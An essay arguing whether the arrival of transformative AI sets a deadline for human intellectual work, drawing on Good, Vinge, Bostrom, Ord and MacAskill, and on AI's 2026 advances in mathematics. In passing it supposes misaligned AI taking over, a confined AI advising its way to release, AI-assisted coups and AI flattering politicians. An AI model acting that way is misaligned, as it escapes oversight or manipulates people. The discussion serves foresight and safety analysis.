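# The singularity as a deadline for intellectual work on transformative AI

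## What does it mean to treat the singularity as a deadline?

Some writers on artificial intelligence believe there is a deadline for human thinking about how the arrival of advanced AI should go. They argue that once AI systems do the research that improves AI, progress could become so fast that a book, essay or policy proposal published afterwards would add nothing, or would reach nobody who can still act on it. If they are right, the usual scholarly habit of taking as long as a problem needs is a bad one for certain problems.

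An author planning a book on what legal rights society should give to digital beings (AI systems that might have interests of their own) has to find a publisher, write the book, get it published and wait until enough people have read it. The time between starting a piece of work and its having an effect is its lead time. The philosopher Toby Ord, who has himself faced the choice of whether to write such a book, estimates in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026) that a book needs about five years to have a real impact, and he puts the chance that AI transforms the world in that time at about 1 in 5. If transformative AI arrives within the lead time, the author may have spent her last useful years on a book that changes nothing, but if she drops the book and transformative AI takes twenty years, the world goes without a book it could have used.

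Ord's forecast concerns *transformative AI*, which means AI that changes civilisation on a large scale. He counts a system as transformative if it could take over the world if it were misaligned (pursuing goals its makers did not intend) and it doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. Other authors use more or less demanding definitions, so a forecast date means little without the definition behind it. A *timeline* is a probability distribution over the date transformative AI arrives, with some chance for next year, some for 2035 and some for the next century. *Superintelligence* is AI that greatly exceeds human ability in nearly every intellectual field. Fitch uses a similar definition to open an interview with the philosopher Nick Bostrom in *Letter from Utopia*. The *takeoff* is the period from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence, and is called fast or slow depending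 on its length. The planned book is *foresight work*, which means research and writing that tries to anticipate the effects of advanced AI and say what people should do about them.

### From the last invention to philosophy with a deadline

The British statistician I. J. Good had the core of the idea in the early 1960s. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) imagined engineers building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then one with that of a human baby at many times the expense, and then a baby Newton for a little more money. They would educate this last machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and far more economical one. At that stage Good expected an "explosive development in science", far faster than any before it, and thought human scientists "might have to take a back seat".

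Three years later, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) gave the process its name. The paper began with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good defined this as a machine that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Since designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines. This would lead to an "intelligence explosion", a rapid rise in AI capability driven by AI systems doing the research that improves AI. The first ultraintelligent machine would therefore be the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

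People sometimes quote Good's remark without the proviso. organism.earth's page of quotations from him, for example, ends the sentence at "ever make". That is a pity, because the shortened remark implies that human thinkers can stop working when the machine arrives, whereas the full one implies that somebody has to make sure the machine is docile before switching it on.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, added the sense of a boundary. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, used the word *singularity* for the point beyond which greater-than-human intelligence drives progress and human models of the future stop working. By extension the word also covers the period that an intelligence explosion would open. Science-fiction writers had felt the point coming first, he thought, as an "opaque wall across the future": they had once placed their unknowable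 post-human civilisations millions of years away, and now their most careful extrapolations ran into the unknowable quite soon. (Good had guessed 1978 for his explosion; Vinge said he would be surprised by anything before 2005 or after 2030.)

Vinge also thought that Good had stopped short of the disturbing part, which is that such a machine would no more be humankind's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He did not believe that anyone could prevent it, because every advance in automation gives its maker a competitive advantage, and a ban just lets someone else get there first. But he thought humans were still free to set the initial conditions. "We are the initiators", he wrote, and even the largest avalanche starts from small things. He conceded that it may not be clear which nudge is the right one.

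Bostrom turned the idea that machines will one day do our inventing for us into advice about what philosophers and mathematicians should work on now. The last chapter of his *Superintelligence* (2014), which calls for "philosophy with a deadline", argues that a discovery is worth only what the world gains by having it sooner, so thinkers should put time-sensitive problems ahead of timeless ones. *Superintelligence 29* (Grace, 2015), a summary for an online reading group, lists his recommendations. They include strategic analysis, above all the search for "crucial considerations", ideas that could turn a seemingly good intervention into a bad one, and capacity building, which means assembling people and donors who take the future seriously and can respond to new information. He also favoured technical work on AI safety.

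### The argument in steps

These authors hold different parts of the argument, and it helps to have all of it in one place:

1. An intelligence explosion is likely enough to plan for.
2. Choices that people make before or during it will be hard to reverse.
3. Human intellectual work can influence those choices beforehand, and much less afterwards.
4. Later AI systems cannot do all of that work in time.
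5. Therefore some work is worth much more if people finish it before the explosion.

The opening premise requires only that an intelligence explosion be likely enough to prepare for, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn down. Some people do expect something close to an explosion. In a summary of their paper *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) for the research organisation Forethought, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse estimate that the cognitive labour AI systems supply is growing more than twentyfold a year. Even if improvements slow to half their rate, they say, AI could overtake all human researchers in its contribution to technological progress, which would produce a century's worth of progress in about ten years. This forecast is an extrapolation and depends on the trends behind it.

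Ord doubts that there will be an intelligence explosion but wants to prepare anyway. In an interview recorded in July 2026, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026), he argues that writing code may not be what holds AI research back, because researchers also have to choose which experiments to run, notice important conceptual problems and invent new architectures. In his view, current systems had not demonstrated those abilities. Even if AI had the full range of research skills, its progress might flatten off because of rising complexity or fundamental limits. But he still finds an explosion credible, and he thinks even a temporary speed-up would be dangerous. If five years of progress happened in one, AI's capabilities could outgrow the methods for controlling them, and societies could miss the small accidents from which they normally learn to regulate a technology. He treats transformative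 AI, however it comes about, as the deadline for alignment, the task of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend.

The argument does not strictly need an intelligence explosion. It keeps the same structure if we replace the explosion with "transformative AI". But a slower transition leaves more time to notice and correct mistakes, which makes the rest of the argument harder to sustain.

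Irreversibility separates a deadline from an ordinary delay. If a parliament can repeal a bad law next year, an essay that arrives a year late may leave the law in place for an extra year. Scholars often do this kind of harm by being slow. A deadline in the strong sense requires *lock-in*, a state in which people can no longer change their values, their institutions or who holds power, or can do so only with great difficulty. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe several choices as forks in the road: who controls superintelligence, what rights digital beings have, and who gets the newly valuable resources beyond Earth. Whether these choices would be hard to reverse is an open question, and the case for a deadline in the strong sense depends largely on the answer.

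The claim about influence has two halves, and one can accept either without the other. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord supports the half about influence falling away. He argues that people who wait for certainty about when transformative AI will come are likely to get it only when events are upon them, and by then they can manage little more than knee-jerk responses. Vinge's thought experiment about confinement suggests a more drastic loss of influence. He imagines a person locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of their own time, the prisoner would surely think of advice for the masters that would also lead to release. If the prisoner is an AI system, the humans outside lose their influence well before they notice.

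But Ord also gives a reason to think that influence might grow before it shrinks. At present, people have to extrapolate to see why advanced AI could be dangerous. Nearer the threshold, they will only have to look at what existing systems can do, and mass unemployment could make slowing AI down popular with voters. His Cold War example supports both starting early and expecting more influence later. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to cut their fleets of nuclear bombers in a way that each could verify, and eventually someone thought of sawing the aircraft in half on the runway, where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord argues that such an idea comes only after people have thought about a problem for a long time, which favours an early start. He adds, though, that the political climate had to shift before anyone could use it, so work finished early may have to wait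 for an audience.

The claim that human work can have influence before the singularity raises a deeper worry. Vinge's wall is supposed to make foresight urgent, but foresight would be useless if nobody could see past the wall. *Anticipatory AI Ethics*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, addresses a milder version of this problem, the complaint that speculation about future AI feeds hype, distracts from present harms and rests on shaky predictions. It proposes confining such work to a "technological horizon", the range of possible worlds that people can understand reasonably well from what they now know about AI and the societies that will use it. It then considers whether transformative AI lies inside that horizon. The deadline argument requires at least part of the transition to lie inside it. That seems plausible for the run-up, when familiar governments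 and companies make the decisions, but much less plausible for whatever comes after.

That leaves the claim that later AI cannot do all the work in time. The natural reply to any talk of deadlines is *deferral*: leave the problem for later, more capable AI systems to solve. Good was already thinking along these lines in 1962, when he wrote that intelligent machines could make useful political and economic suggestions, and would need to, in order to make up for the problems that their own existence caused. An editor's note at the end of the same essay put in a reservation. Some problems might be so intractable that even a very good machine would need a very long time to make headway, and humans might draw clues from experiences that nobody can translate into machine language. (The editor had psychical research in mind.)

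MacAskill and Moorhouse make a stronger case, based on timing rather than on what machines can think. They grant that aligned superintelligence could solve some of the problems they list, but they argue that others will arrive before it does. They also argue that some solutions are feasible only if people work on them before the intelligence explosion, such as an agreement to share power afterwards or the reform of slow-moving institutions. This argument can hold even if AI eventually does every kind of intellectual work better than any human.

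The conclusion is only that some work gains from being finished early. It does not follow that all work on AI must be done before the explosion, or that later work is worthless. The argument also does not supply a date. Ord compares the approach of advanced AI to walking up a mountain into cloud. The haze thickens gradually, so the hikers cannot say exactly when they entered the cloud, though once they are above it they can tell that they passed through it. A deadline of this sort is a gradual transition, and the time for different pieces of work may run out at different points during it.

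### Three ways to be too late

Suppose the author finishes her book on digital beings, but it comes out too late. "Too late" could mean three quite different things, which writers on the subject often confuse.

**AI does the work better.** An AI system writes a more thorough treatise in an afternoon, and nobody reads hers. This is the back seat Good described. It is hard on the author, but the world loses nothing, since it has a better treatise than hers. Taken alone, the prospect of redundancy gives her a reason to spend five years on something else rather than a reason to hurry.

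**The people who decide can no longer be influenced.** Parliament might still have to vote on the status of digital beings, but events would be moving too fast for any legislator to read a three-hundred-page argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this shortage of time by default, because the transition would leave no room for extended deliberation or slow trial and error. Or the decision might have passed to a few executives who listen only to their own staff and AI systems. Either way, the machine's better treatise may do no more good than hers unless someone in charge asks for it.

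**The decision has already been made.** In this scenario, companies have built millions of digital beings and own them as property, courts have settled the law on that ownership, and the owners are powerful enough to block any change. A brilliant book, by a human or a machine, can explain what went wrong, but it comes too late to prevent it.

These need not happen together, and the deadline argument depends on their order. Ord suspects that even an extraordinarily intelligent system might at first resemble a gifted graduate who lacks practical experience and other people's trust. It could lag behind senior professionals by six months to 20 years, depending on the job. So companies might fix the status of digital beings in their contracts and designs while AI is still mediocre at legal philosophy. In that case, the author's book, if it is out, would be among the best work available when the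 choice is made, so its timing matters enormously.

If the order is reversed, most of the urgency disappears. If AI can write an excellent treatise years before anyone has to decide, and the people deciding are willing to read it, she can leave the subject alone. Knowing when legislatures and companies will settle the question is therefore more useful to her than a forecast of when AI will write better than she can. One complication, which goes back to Good's proviso, is that legislators deciding what rights to give AI systems would have some reason to distrust an AI system's treatise on the matter, however good it was, and might still want one that a human had written beforehand.

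## Which intellectual work loses value if AI will soon do it better?

Most scholars work on questions that no parliament will vote on, so their results cannot come too late to inform a decision. For a number theorist who spends ten years on the prime numbers, the worst that can happen is that an AI system proves her theorem first, or proves it soon afterwards more easily. Bostrom thinks that even this gives her a reason to consider working on something else, and his reasoning can be written as a simple formula.

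### How much sooner the world gets an answer

If one mathematician doesn't prove a theorem, another probably will. When valuing her proof, Bostrom therefore counts only how much sooner it came than the proof that would have come anyway.

If superintelligence would make a discovery soon after it arrives, then making that discovery now only means having it a few years earlier. *Superintelligence 29* summarizes Bostrom's view that those years matter little for many questions in mathematics and philosophy. People have argued about free will since antiquity and could presumably wait another thirty years for an answer, and later thinkers, human or machine, will probably be better equipped to find it. He concludes that people can set such questions aside while they improve the odds of a good transition, after which far better minds could take them up.

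Bostrom repeats a colleague's remark that the Fields Medal shows its winner could have done something important but didn't. The medal is the highest honour in mathematics, awarded every four years to at most four people under 40. The remark is unfair to mathematics, which has often turned out to be important, but it conveys Bostrom's worry about first-rate thinkers spending their best years on work that could have waited. When the reading group discussed the chapter, it considered whether potential Fields medallists should move into AI safety, and one participant asked why actual medallists shouldn't.

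The formula is:

value = yearly benefit × the smaller of (years until others would find it) and (years until AI would find it)

Take a theorem that other mathematicians would prove in 50 years. In a world without capable AI, proving it today gives everyone 50 extra years of whatever the theorem is good for. If capable AI arrives in 10 years and proves the theorem at once, today's proof gives everyone 10 extra years, so it keeps a fifth of its value. Other cases come out quite differently:

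| Years until others would find it | Years until AI would find it | Years gained | Share of value kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 10 | 20% |
| 50 | 25 | 25 | 50% |
| 12 | 10 | 10 | 83% |
| 5 | 10 | 5 | 100% |

Work that is furthest ahead of its time loses the most value if AI will soon do it better. Suppose AI will be able to prove two theorems in ten years. Without AI, a rival would publish the first in five years, and the second would take fifty. Proving the first now still makes it available five years early, so it loses no value. Proving the second now makes it available only ten years early instead of fifty. If the theorems have equal yearly benefits, the second is still the better one to prove, but it is now twice as valuable as the first rather than ten times.

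The formula measures the lead over AI from the day of the discovery, so anyone deciding what to start has to subtract the time the work takes. If AI will be able to do the same work in ten years, a theorem that takes four years to prove gives a lead of six years, and a scholarly dictionary that takes twelve years gives none. A short lead can still be enough if the yearly benefit is large. A vaccine that saves 100,000 lives a year is well worth having one year early, even if an AI system would design a better one the year after.

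When a mathematician solves a problem early, it also frees whoever would have solved it later to do something else, which has some value. But if the later solver is an AI system that can work on thousands of problems at once, freeing it from one of them is worth almost nothing.

### Which work AI would overtake

The formula fits best where people want the answer and do not care how they get it, as with routine literature reviews, improvements to algorithms, and most theorems used to prove other theorems. AI will overtake this work, so someone choosing a long project of this kind should ask how many years of use it will get.

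The value of work that shapes the transition depends on whether it is ready in time for key decisions, not on how many years it is used. A method for checking whether an AI system pursues its makers' goals is extremely valuable if it is ready when a company decides whether to release a dangerous system, and perhaps worthless a month later. Having it ten years early rather than one adds only a safety margin. Such work keeps its value only if later AI systems could not have done it in time, which has to be argued separately.

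The remaining group is work that people value for its own sake or for the understanding it gives them. The existence of better recordings is no reason for an amateur cellist to stop playing. A historian may write about her home town mainly so that she and her neighbours will understand it, and a machine that produced the same book would not have given her the experience of spending years in the archive. The formula leaves out this value because it treats a discovery as worth the same whoever makes it.

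A single project can belong to more than one group. The question of what makes a being conscious is eternal, but a court would also want an answer before ruling on the legal status of digital beings.

### A Fields medallist leaves mathematics

Mathematics is a good test because Bostrom used it as an example of work that can wait, and AI systems became very good at it in 2026. In July of that year Jacob Tsimerman, a professor at the University of Toronto, won a Fields Medal. At the winners' press conference he announced that he was leaving mathematics to work on AI safety at OpenAI, according to Scientific American's *The summer AI ate math*. The reading group had asked for an actual Fields medallist eleven years earlier.

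Jacob Tsimerman's reasons are similar to Bostrom's. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicted that AI would be better than mathematicians at mathematics within two years. If AI gets there in two years instead of ten, the theorem that was 50 years away keeps 4 per cent of its value. He had stopped taking graduate students because a conventional research project might prepare them for a career that would no longer exist. He had also written a taxonomy of the ways AI could cause human extinction, and BetaKit's *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize* reports that he considers AI safety the most important issue of our time.

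The argument also depends on Tsimerman having something to offer AI safety, a point its admirers tend to overlook. He thinks that mathematicians can help explain how systems of AI agents behave, and can prove that such systems will not act in unintended ways. A mathematician whose skills were of no use to AI safety would do the world no good by giving up mathematics. Tsimerman also had a personal reason to leave. He told Quanta that he loves solving hard problems and being the first to do it, and a machine that always gets there first spoils that. So he had less to lose by leaving than a colleague who does mathematics for its beauty. Even so, according to the description of an interview on the podcast TOE, he was grieving as he left, and he meant to leave only for a time.

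Many mathematicians at the congress saw Tsimerman's decision as a betrayal. Some told Scientific American that he was frightening young people about their prospects and was naïve to think he could change OpenAI from within. A few thought that the medal, which is supposed to free a young person for a lifetime of mathematics, should have gone to someone else. Michael Harris of Columbia University complained that a Fields medallist who predicts the end of human mathematicians is bound to discourage people from entering the field. Tsimerman replied that people should be able to say true things even when they are scary.

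These complaints are mostly about the effects of what he said, and could all be fair even if his forecast is right. Others disagreed with the forecast itself. Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them* drew on conversations with more than 20 mathematicians at the congress. Many were optimistic about their own work, at least for the near future, and a fair number expected AI to keep complementing rather than replacing them.

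### The 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, largely written by an unreleased model and covering 372 groups of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) reviewed the claims a few days later in *On mass-produced math*. OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 open problems. It claimed full solutions for 63 per cent of the 372 published groups and solutions of special cases for another 27 per cent. The average result took about three hours' worth of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at between $100 and $1,000. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* lists some of the famous results, including a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central open question about which problems computers can solve even approximately.

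About 42 per cent of the main results, roughly 156 of the 372, came with a proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every logical step. Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. OpenAI credited an internal audit with catching the error, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) credits outside experts. The share with Lean proofs was still about 42 per cent in the Infobae article, which appeared in late November. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expected most of the results to prove right or fixable, but he expected errors, possibly serious ones, among the proofs without a Lean check.

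A Lean check confirms that a proof establishes the statement someone typed in, but that statement may not be the one mathematicians care about. When Leech and colleagues wrote, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The worry is real. In September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow that carries a million-dollar prize. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then found that the Lean proof did not correspond to the written paper, as Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) explains. Hansen thinks the code does contain a valid solution, but not the one in the paper.

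There are also few people to do the checking. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at thirty manuscripts in his speciality and found seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Some papers were barely readable. A mathematician writing in Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) described a senior colleague who found one of his favourite problems on the list, tried to read the solution and gave up.

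Some AI results have had closer scrutiny. In May, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved a conjecture of Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in the plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Outside mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper explaining it. In October, OpenAI claimed to have proved that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, rests on sound mathematics. Five outside physicists checked that the Lean code matched the problem and said on 10 November that they were satisfied, though Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes them admitting that they do not fully understand the 1,147-page written proof. *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt*, a post on a Columbia University mathematics blog, objects that the official statement of the prize problem excludes the weak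 kind of existence that the model proved. This objection does not challenge the proof's validity.

On 23 November, OpenAI and Anthropic published proofs of Leslie Valiant's 1979 conjecture that some easily defined algebraic expressions cannot be calculated efficiently. Anthropic's proof passed three independently built checking programs, but Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026) found no public record of a thorough check by human mathematicians.

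The errors and the secrecy are good reasons to distrust any single claim in the release, but Bostrom's argument still applies to people who prove theorems. If only the formalised results hold up, and their formal statements match the original problems, one model still settled more than a hundred open problems cheaply. The French Fields medallist Hugo Duminil-Copin found that the release solved sixteen problems he had worked on for years, and e15's *Špičkový matematik se v noci rozplakal* reports that he wept. If he had solved one of them in October 2024, and if OpenAI's solution holds, the world would have had the result two years sooner.

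Still, the number of years until AI finds a given theorem has not fallen to zero. OpenAI published results on about 9 per cent of the problems it posed. It published only the results it considered significant, so the success rate may be higher, but it says that thousands of problems remained unsolved. The formula should also count the years until people can rely on an AI result, including the wait for someone to check it.

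Researchers can also shorten their own lead by talking about their work. After the Navier–Stokes announcement, two mathematicians who had been working on the problem alleged that OpenAI had accessed their data and used their ideas, which OpenAI denied. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, wrote in a comment reproduced by Willison (2026) that even a rumour that someone is working on a problem can now set off a massive AI effort to solve it. He feared that mathematicians would respond by keeping promising ideas to themselves.

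### What the formula leaves out

Basic research often pays off in unexpected areas. Alex Kontorovich of Rutgers University gave two examples in Quanta Magazine's *Live from ICM 2026* (2026), a recorded panel discussion. Nothing practical depended on whether Fermat's Last Theorem was true, but attempts to prove it opened up large parts of modern number theory. Whether Euclid's fifth postulate follows from the other four seemed an even more useless question, but work on it over two thousand years led to Einstein's general theory of relativity.

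Such examples show that the yearly benefit of pure mathematics is higher than it looks. They are a weaker argument for the work of a mathematician with ten years left before AI catches up, because only the benefits that come within those ten years count. An application that takes a century to appear would come at about the same time whether she proves the theorem today or an AI system proves it in 2036. Some side benefits do come quickly. Kontorovich mentions that a week after the disproof of Erdős's conjecture, human mathematicians used its techniques to settle the apparently unrelated sum-product problem. But a machine produced those techniques, so the example supports reading AI proofs at least as much as writing human ones.

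Kontorovich points out that Gauss made long tables of primes by hand, and might never have noticed how their frequency relates to the logarithm if he hadn't. People who get their answers from a machine may miss what they would have noticed while working them out. Nobody can say how large this loss would be, and Kontorovich himself thinks the technology is worth it. I think the loss justifies having some people, though not most, keep working on problems by hand.

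The argument from training is stronger. Proving a minor theorem matters because it teaches a student to think, even though an AI system could usually prove the same theorem next year. Tsimerman's doctoral supervisor, Peter Sarnak, kept giving him problems he was unlikely to solve, so that he would learn what makes hard problems hard. That training made Tsimerman someone an AI safety team would want. If every talented student had taken Bostrom's advice at 18, fewer people would be able to check a Lean statement or prove anything about AI agents. Scientific American quotes Sutherland on the value of having "an expert human in the loop", although he does not know how long that value will last or how to train the next such expert.

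So researchers should postpone the problems but keep training students. This exemption is narrower than it sounds, because a student can learn to work through hard problems just as well by studying AI systems as by studying prime numbers, provided that supervisors can set her a suitable problem. The exemption also weakens as timelines shorten, since a five-year doctorate does not help with a transition that is over in three years.

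AI may also come late. The formula takes a single date, but a timeline is a spread of dates, so the calculation should use the average number of years gained. Suppose a mathematician thinks there is an even chance that AI will prove her theorem in 10 years, and an even chance that it will take longer than the 50 years her colleagues would need. Proving it now gains 10 years in the first case and 50 in the second, an average of 30. The theorem therefore keeps 60 per cent of its value, compared with 20 per cent if AI were certain to arrive in 10 years. Someone who drops a good project because she used only the middle date of her timeline has probably made a mistake.

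In mathematics, though, the case for a late arrival has weakened. In March 2025 Daniel Litt, a mathematician at the University of Toronto known for resisting hype, gave three-to-one odds that AI tools would not autonomously produce papers on a par with the year's best by 2030. By February 2026, before any of the results described above, he expected to lose the bet, according to Marginal Revolution's *Daniel Litt on AI and Math* (2026).

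AI may take much longer to surpass people in other subjects than in mathematics. Software such as Lean can check whether a proof is valid, so AI companies can train a model on millions of attempts and reward the ones that work. No such software exists for arguments about free will or the causes of the First World War. On Quanta's panel, Ravi Vakil, the president of the American Mathematical Society, made a similar distinction between tasks with enough examples to learn from and situations unlike anything seen before. He offered to bet $20 that no AI would write a Pulitzer Prize-winning novel within three years. A philosopher therefore cannot use progress in mathematics to predict when AI will do her work better, and for her the late-arrival objection still has considerable force.

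Work done for the sake of understanding may keep its value even if AI does it better. Akshay Venkatesh, who won a Fields Medal in 2018, recalled on the same panel that he arrived at graduate school to find people much better at mathematics than he was, and was happy to spend his life on it anyway. Vakil compared human discovery to being the first person to see a lake on a new island, which is a joy even if a drone would have flown over it sooner or later. He also told Scientific American that AI had made mathematics more fun in the summer of 2026. Days before the congress, Anthropic's Claude Fable had disproved the Jacobian conjecture, a longstanding claim about systems of polynomial equations, with a counterexample short enough to fit in a tweet. Leading mathematicians then gathered on a blog to work out why the conjecture had failed.

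The Jacobian episode shows that AI can create work for people who want to understand, and the five physicists with their 1,147 pages have plenty of it ahead of them. This may not last. Steven Strogatz, one of the panel's hosts, expects AI to become better than people at explaining mathematics as well as at proving it, and expository books would then lose their value in the same way as theorems did. But a reader still has to do the work of following even a brilliant explanation. No machine can do that for her, so this part of the value of mathematics survives no matter when AI reaches that level.

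The pleasure of doing mathematics does not outweigh everything else. If the transition is dangerous, a mathematician who could make it safer has to weigh her pleasure in the prime numbers against many lives. Someone in the 2015 reading group asked whether the violinists on the *Titanic* should have stopped playing and tried to save more people. That depends on whether they would have been any good with the lifeboats, and most mathematicians do not yet know whether they would be any good at making the transition safer.

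## Which work cannot be left to later AI systems?

A number theorist can leave her problem to a future AI system because the delay does no terrible harm. It is less clear that someone writing a book on digital beings can do the same, but many people who expect superintelligence would advise both to leave their subjects to AI and work on alignment.

### The case for deferral

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse describe, then argue against, the view that only alignment needs work now. On this view, early proposals for the rights of digital beings, for example, would be wasted. If superintelligence turns out badly misaligned, it will take over and the proposals won't matter. If it turns out aligned, people can ask it to work out those rights, and it will do so better than they could have.

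The argument does not depend on how likely alignment is, which makes it stronger than it first looks. If preparation adds nothing when alignment fails and nothing when it succeeds, it adds nothing on average, whether the chance of success is 1 per cent or 99 per cent.

There would also be far more workers later, if AI's research effort keeps growing as fast as MacAskill and Moorhouse expect. A million AI researchers, each only as good as a capable person, could do as much work on space law in about nine hours as a hundred scholars could in ten years, if the work divides up neatly. Later workers would also know things that scholars today have to guess, such as which technologies had been developed. A lawyer in 1925 preparing for the next hundred years, for example, would have had trouble planning for the internet.

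Some work can be left to later AI systems. MacAskill and Moorhouse say that if AI is about to transform drug discovery, there is limited value in searching for drug candidates by hand, since the early finds matter only until the AI arrives. They would also postpone most preparation for nanotechnology and for technologies that shape human preferences, because both probably come late in an intelligence explosion. They still want a few people to build up expertise in each.

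The argument for leaving work to later AI systems is weakest in the case where alignment succeeds. An aligned superintelligence solves the remaining problems only if it arrives before they do, while good solutions are still available, and only if the people in charge of it ask for help and listen to the answer. The word "aligned" also leaves open whose goals the system pursues, and they could be a dictator's.

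### Problems that arrive early and chances that close

Some problems will come before any AI that could manage them. MacAskill and Moorhouse think we may well get AI that can disrupt public reasoning before we get AI that can competently govern such systems. In their more worrying example, a general or a company chief might use AI of middling ability to take complete control of a country. A superintelligence built afterwards could in principle restore the earlier balance of power, but it would belong to the people who had seized control. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this danger to come earlier than an AI takeover, because an AI-driven coup is easier with the willing help of people who are already powerful.

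Sometimes people can postpone the problem instead of solving it early. For example, nations could agree that nobody will send settlement probes beyond the Solar System for now, which would leave time to consult a superintelligence about who should own the stars. But people would still have to negotiate the postponement early.

Some problems will arise late, but the opportunity to influence them comes early. Governments are now setting norms for autonomous weapons, and those norms could affect how many drones they build during an intelligence explosion. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expected major new agreements on outer space by around 2027, and they point out that the last significant one went nearly sixty years effectively unchanged. This is a good reason to take part in the drafting, but also to worry about rushing it, because a bad rule could last as long as a good one. Such rules might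 also not survive an intelligence explosion at all. The safest early agreements are probably those that forbid a few irreversible actions and leave the rest open.

Time lags create another kind of early deadline. A superintelligence could draft a treaty in seconds, but governments would still need time to consult, bargain and ratify. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the last century's technology arriving ten times faster while people stay the same. The Cuban Missile Crisis would last 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. They compare this to everyone living through 1925 to 2025 while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

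Human learning is slow too. If people still make the big decisions after superintelligence arrives, they will rely partly on what they already know, and a minister who first hears of digital beings in the week of the vote will not master the subject in time. Leaders also change slowly. Terms last years, and replacing a chief executive can take months or longer, so the people in charge during a short transition will mostly be those who were in charge when it began. These lags can shrink, since governments sometimes act quickly in a crisis, but a crisis doesn't make people understand a subject faster, and understanding is usually what matters for foresight work.

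### A bargain that works only before the race is decided

Some agreements are possible only while nobody knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a deal in which the United States and China each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if they win the race to superintelligence. They claim that a guaranteed 20 per cent of power and resources is worth more than a 20 per cent chance of getting all of them.

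Suppose one rival has an 80 per cent chance of winning and the other 20 per cent. They can race, with the winner taking everything, or agree now to an 80/20 split whoever wins. Which option they prefer depends on how they value shares of the world. Assume each values a share at its square root, so that everything is worth 1, a fifth is worth about 0.45, and nothing is worth 0.

| | Average value of racing | Value of the agreed split |
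|---|---|---|
| Stronger rival | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Weaker rival | 0.20 | 0.45 |

Both rivals do better by agreeing because each extra share of the world is worth less to its owner than the one before. If value rose in direct proportion to the share, the stronger rival would get 0.80 and the weaker one 0.20 whether they agreed or raced, and neither would have any reason to negotiate. If each rival cared mostly about total domination, as a leader who wants to rule everyone does, both would prefer to race. A government that mainly wants safety and prosperity for its citizens probably fits the assumption of diminishing value, since 80 per cent of a vastly richer world would provide nearly as much of both as anyone could use.

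Once the stronger rival has won, it holds a world worth 1 and would have to give up a fifth of it to keep its word. MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that the deal should be made before superintelligence exists. With these numbers, it would have to be made even earlier. The stronger rival values a guaranteed 80 per cent at 0.89, so it accepts the split only while its chance of winning is below about 89 per cent. It could become more confident than that, and so refuse to agree, years before anyone wins.

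The rivals would also need a way to bind themselves, since the winner will be tempted to cheat. MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that making such promises credible is very hard, although AI might help. Inspecting data centres, verifying what a rival's systems will do and writing terms that both legislatures could ratify are all slow, and somebody has to finish this work while both sides are still unsure of winning. A domestic agreement looks easier. Almost everyone in the United States might agree today that no tiny group should be able to seize the government, but they will agree less readily once it is clear which group could do it.

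### Shaping the help that will arrive

MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people can change when useful help from AI arrives, what it is like and who gets it. So far that help has been treated as fixed, as if superintelligence will arrive and answer questions whatever people do beforehand.

People can bring forward the point at which AI systems give useful advice on a subject by collecting good data on it, or by turning a vague worry into questions that an AI system could work on. During an intelligence explosion, even a few months' head start might determine whether advice arrives before or after a decision. Governments may also be slow to use AI advice. When the paper came out in 2025, rules on procurement and data made it hard for civil servants in sensitive posts in Britain and America to use the most powerful models that the public used. Officials may also ignore good advice because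 they don't trust it, and trust takes time to build. Many politicians already choose loyal friends as advisers when they could hire impartial experts.

The advice AI systems give depends partly on model specifications, the documents in which companies set out how their systems should behave. A system might have instructions to obey both the US Constitution and the President, and someone has to decide beforehand what it should do when the President orders something that may be unconstitutional. Someone also has to decide beforehand whether it should flatter a politician's existing views or question them. The advice might go to a handful of company leaders or to almost everyone. If only a small group had superintelligent advisers, outsiders would find it difficult to hold that group to account.

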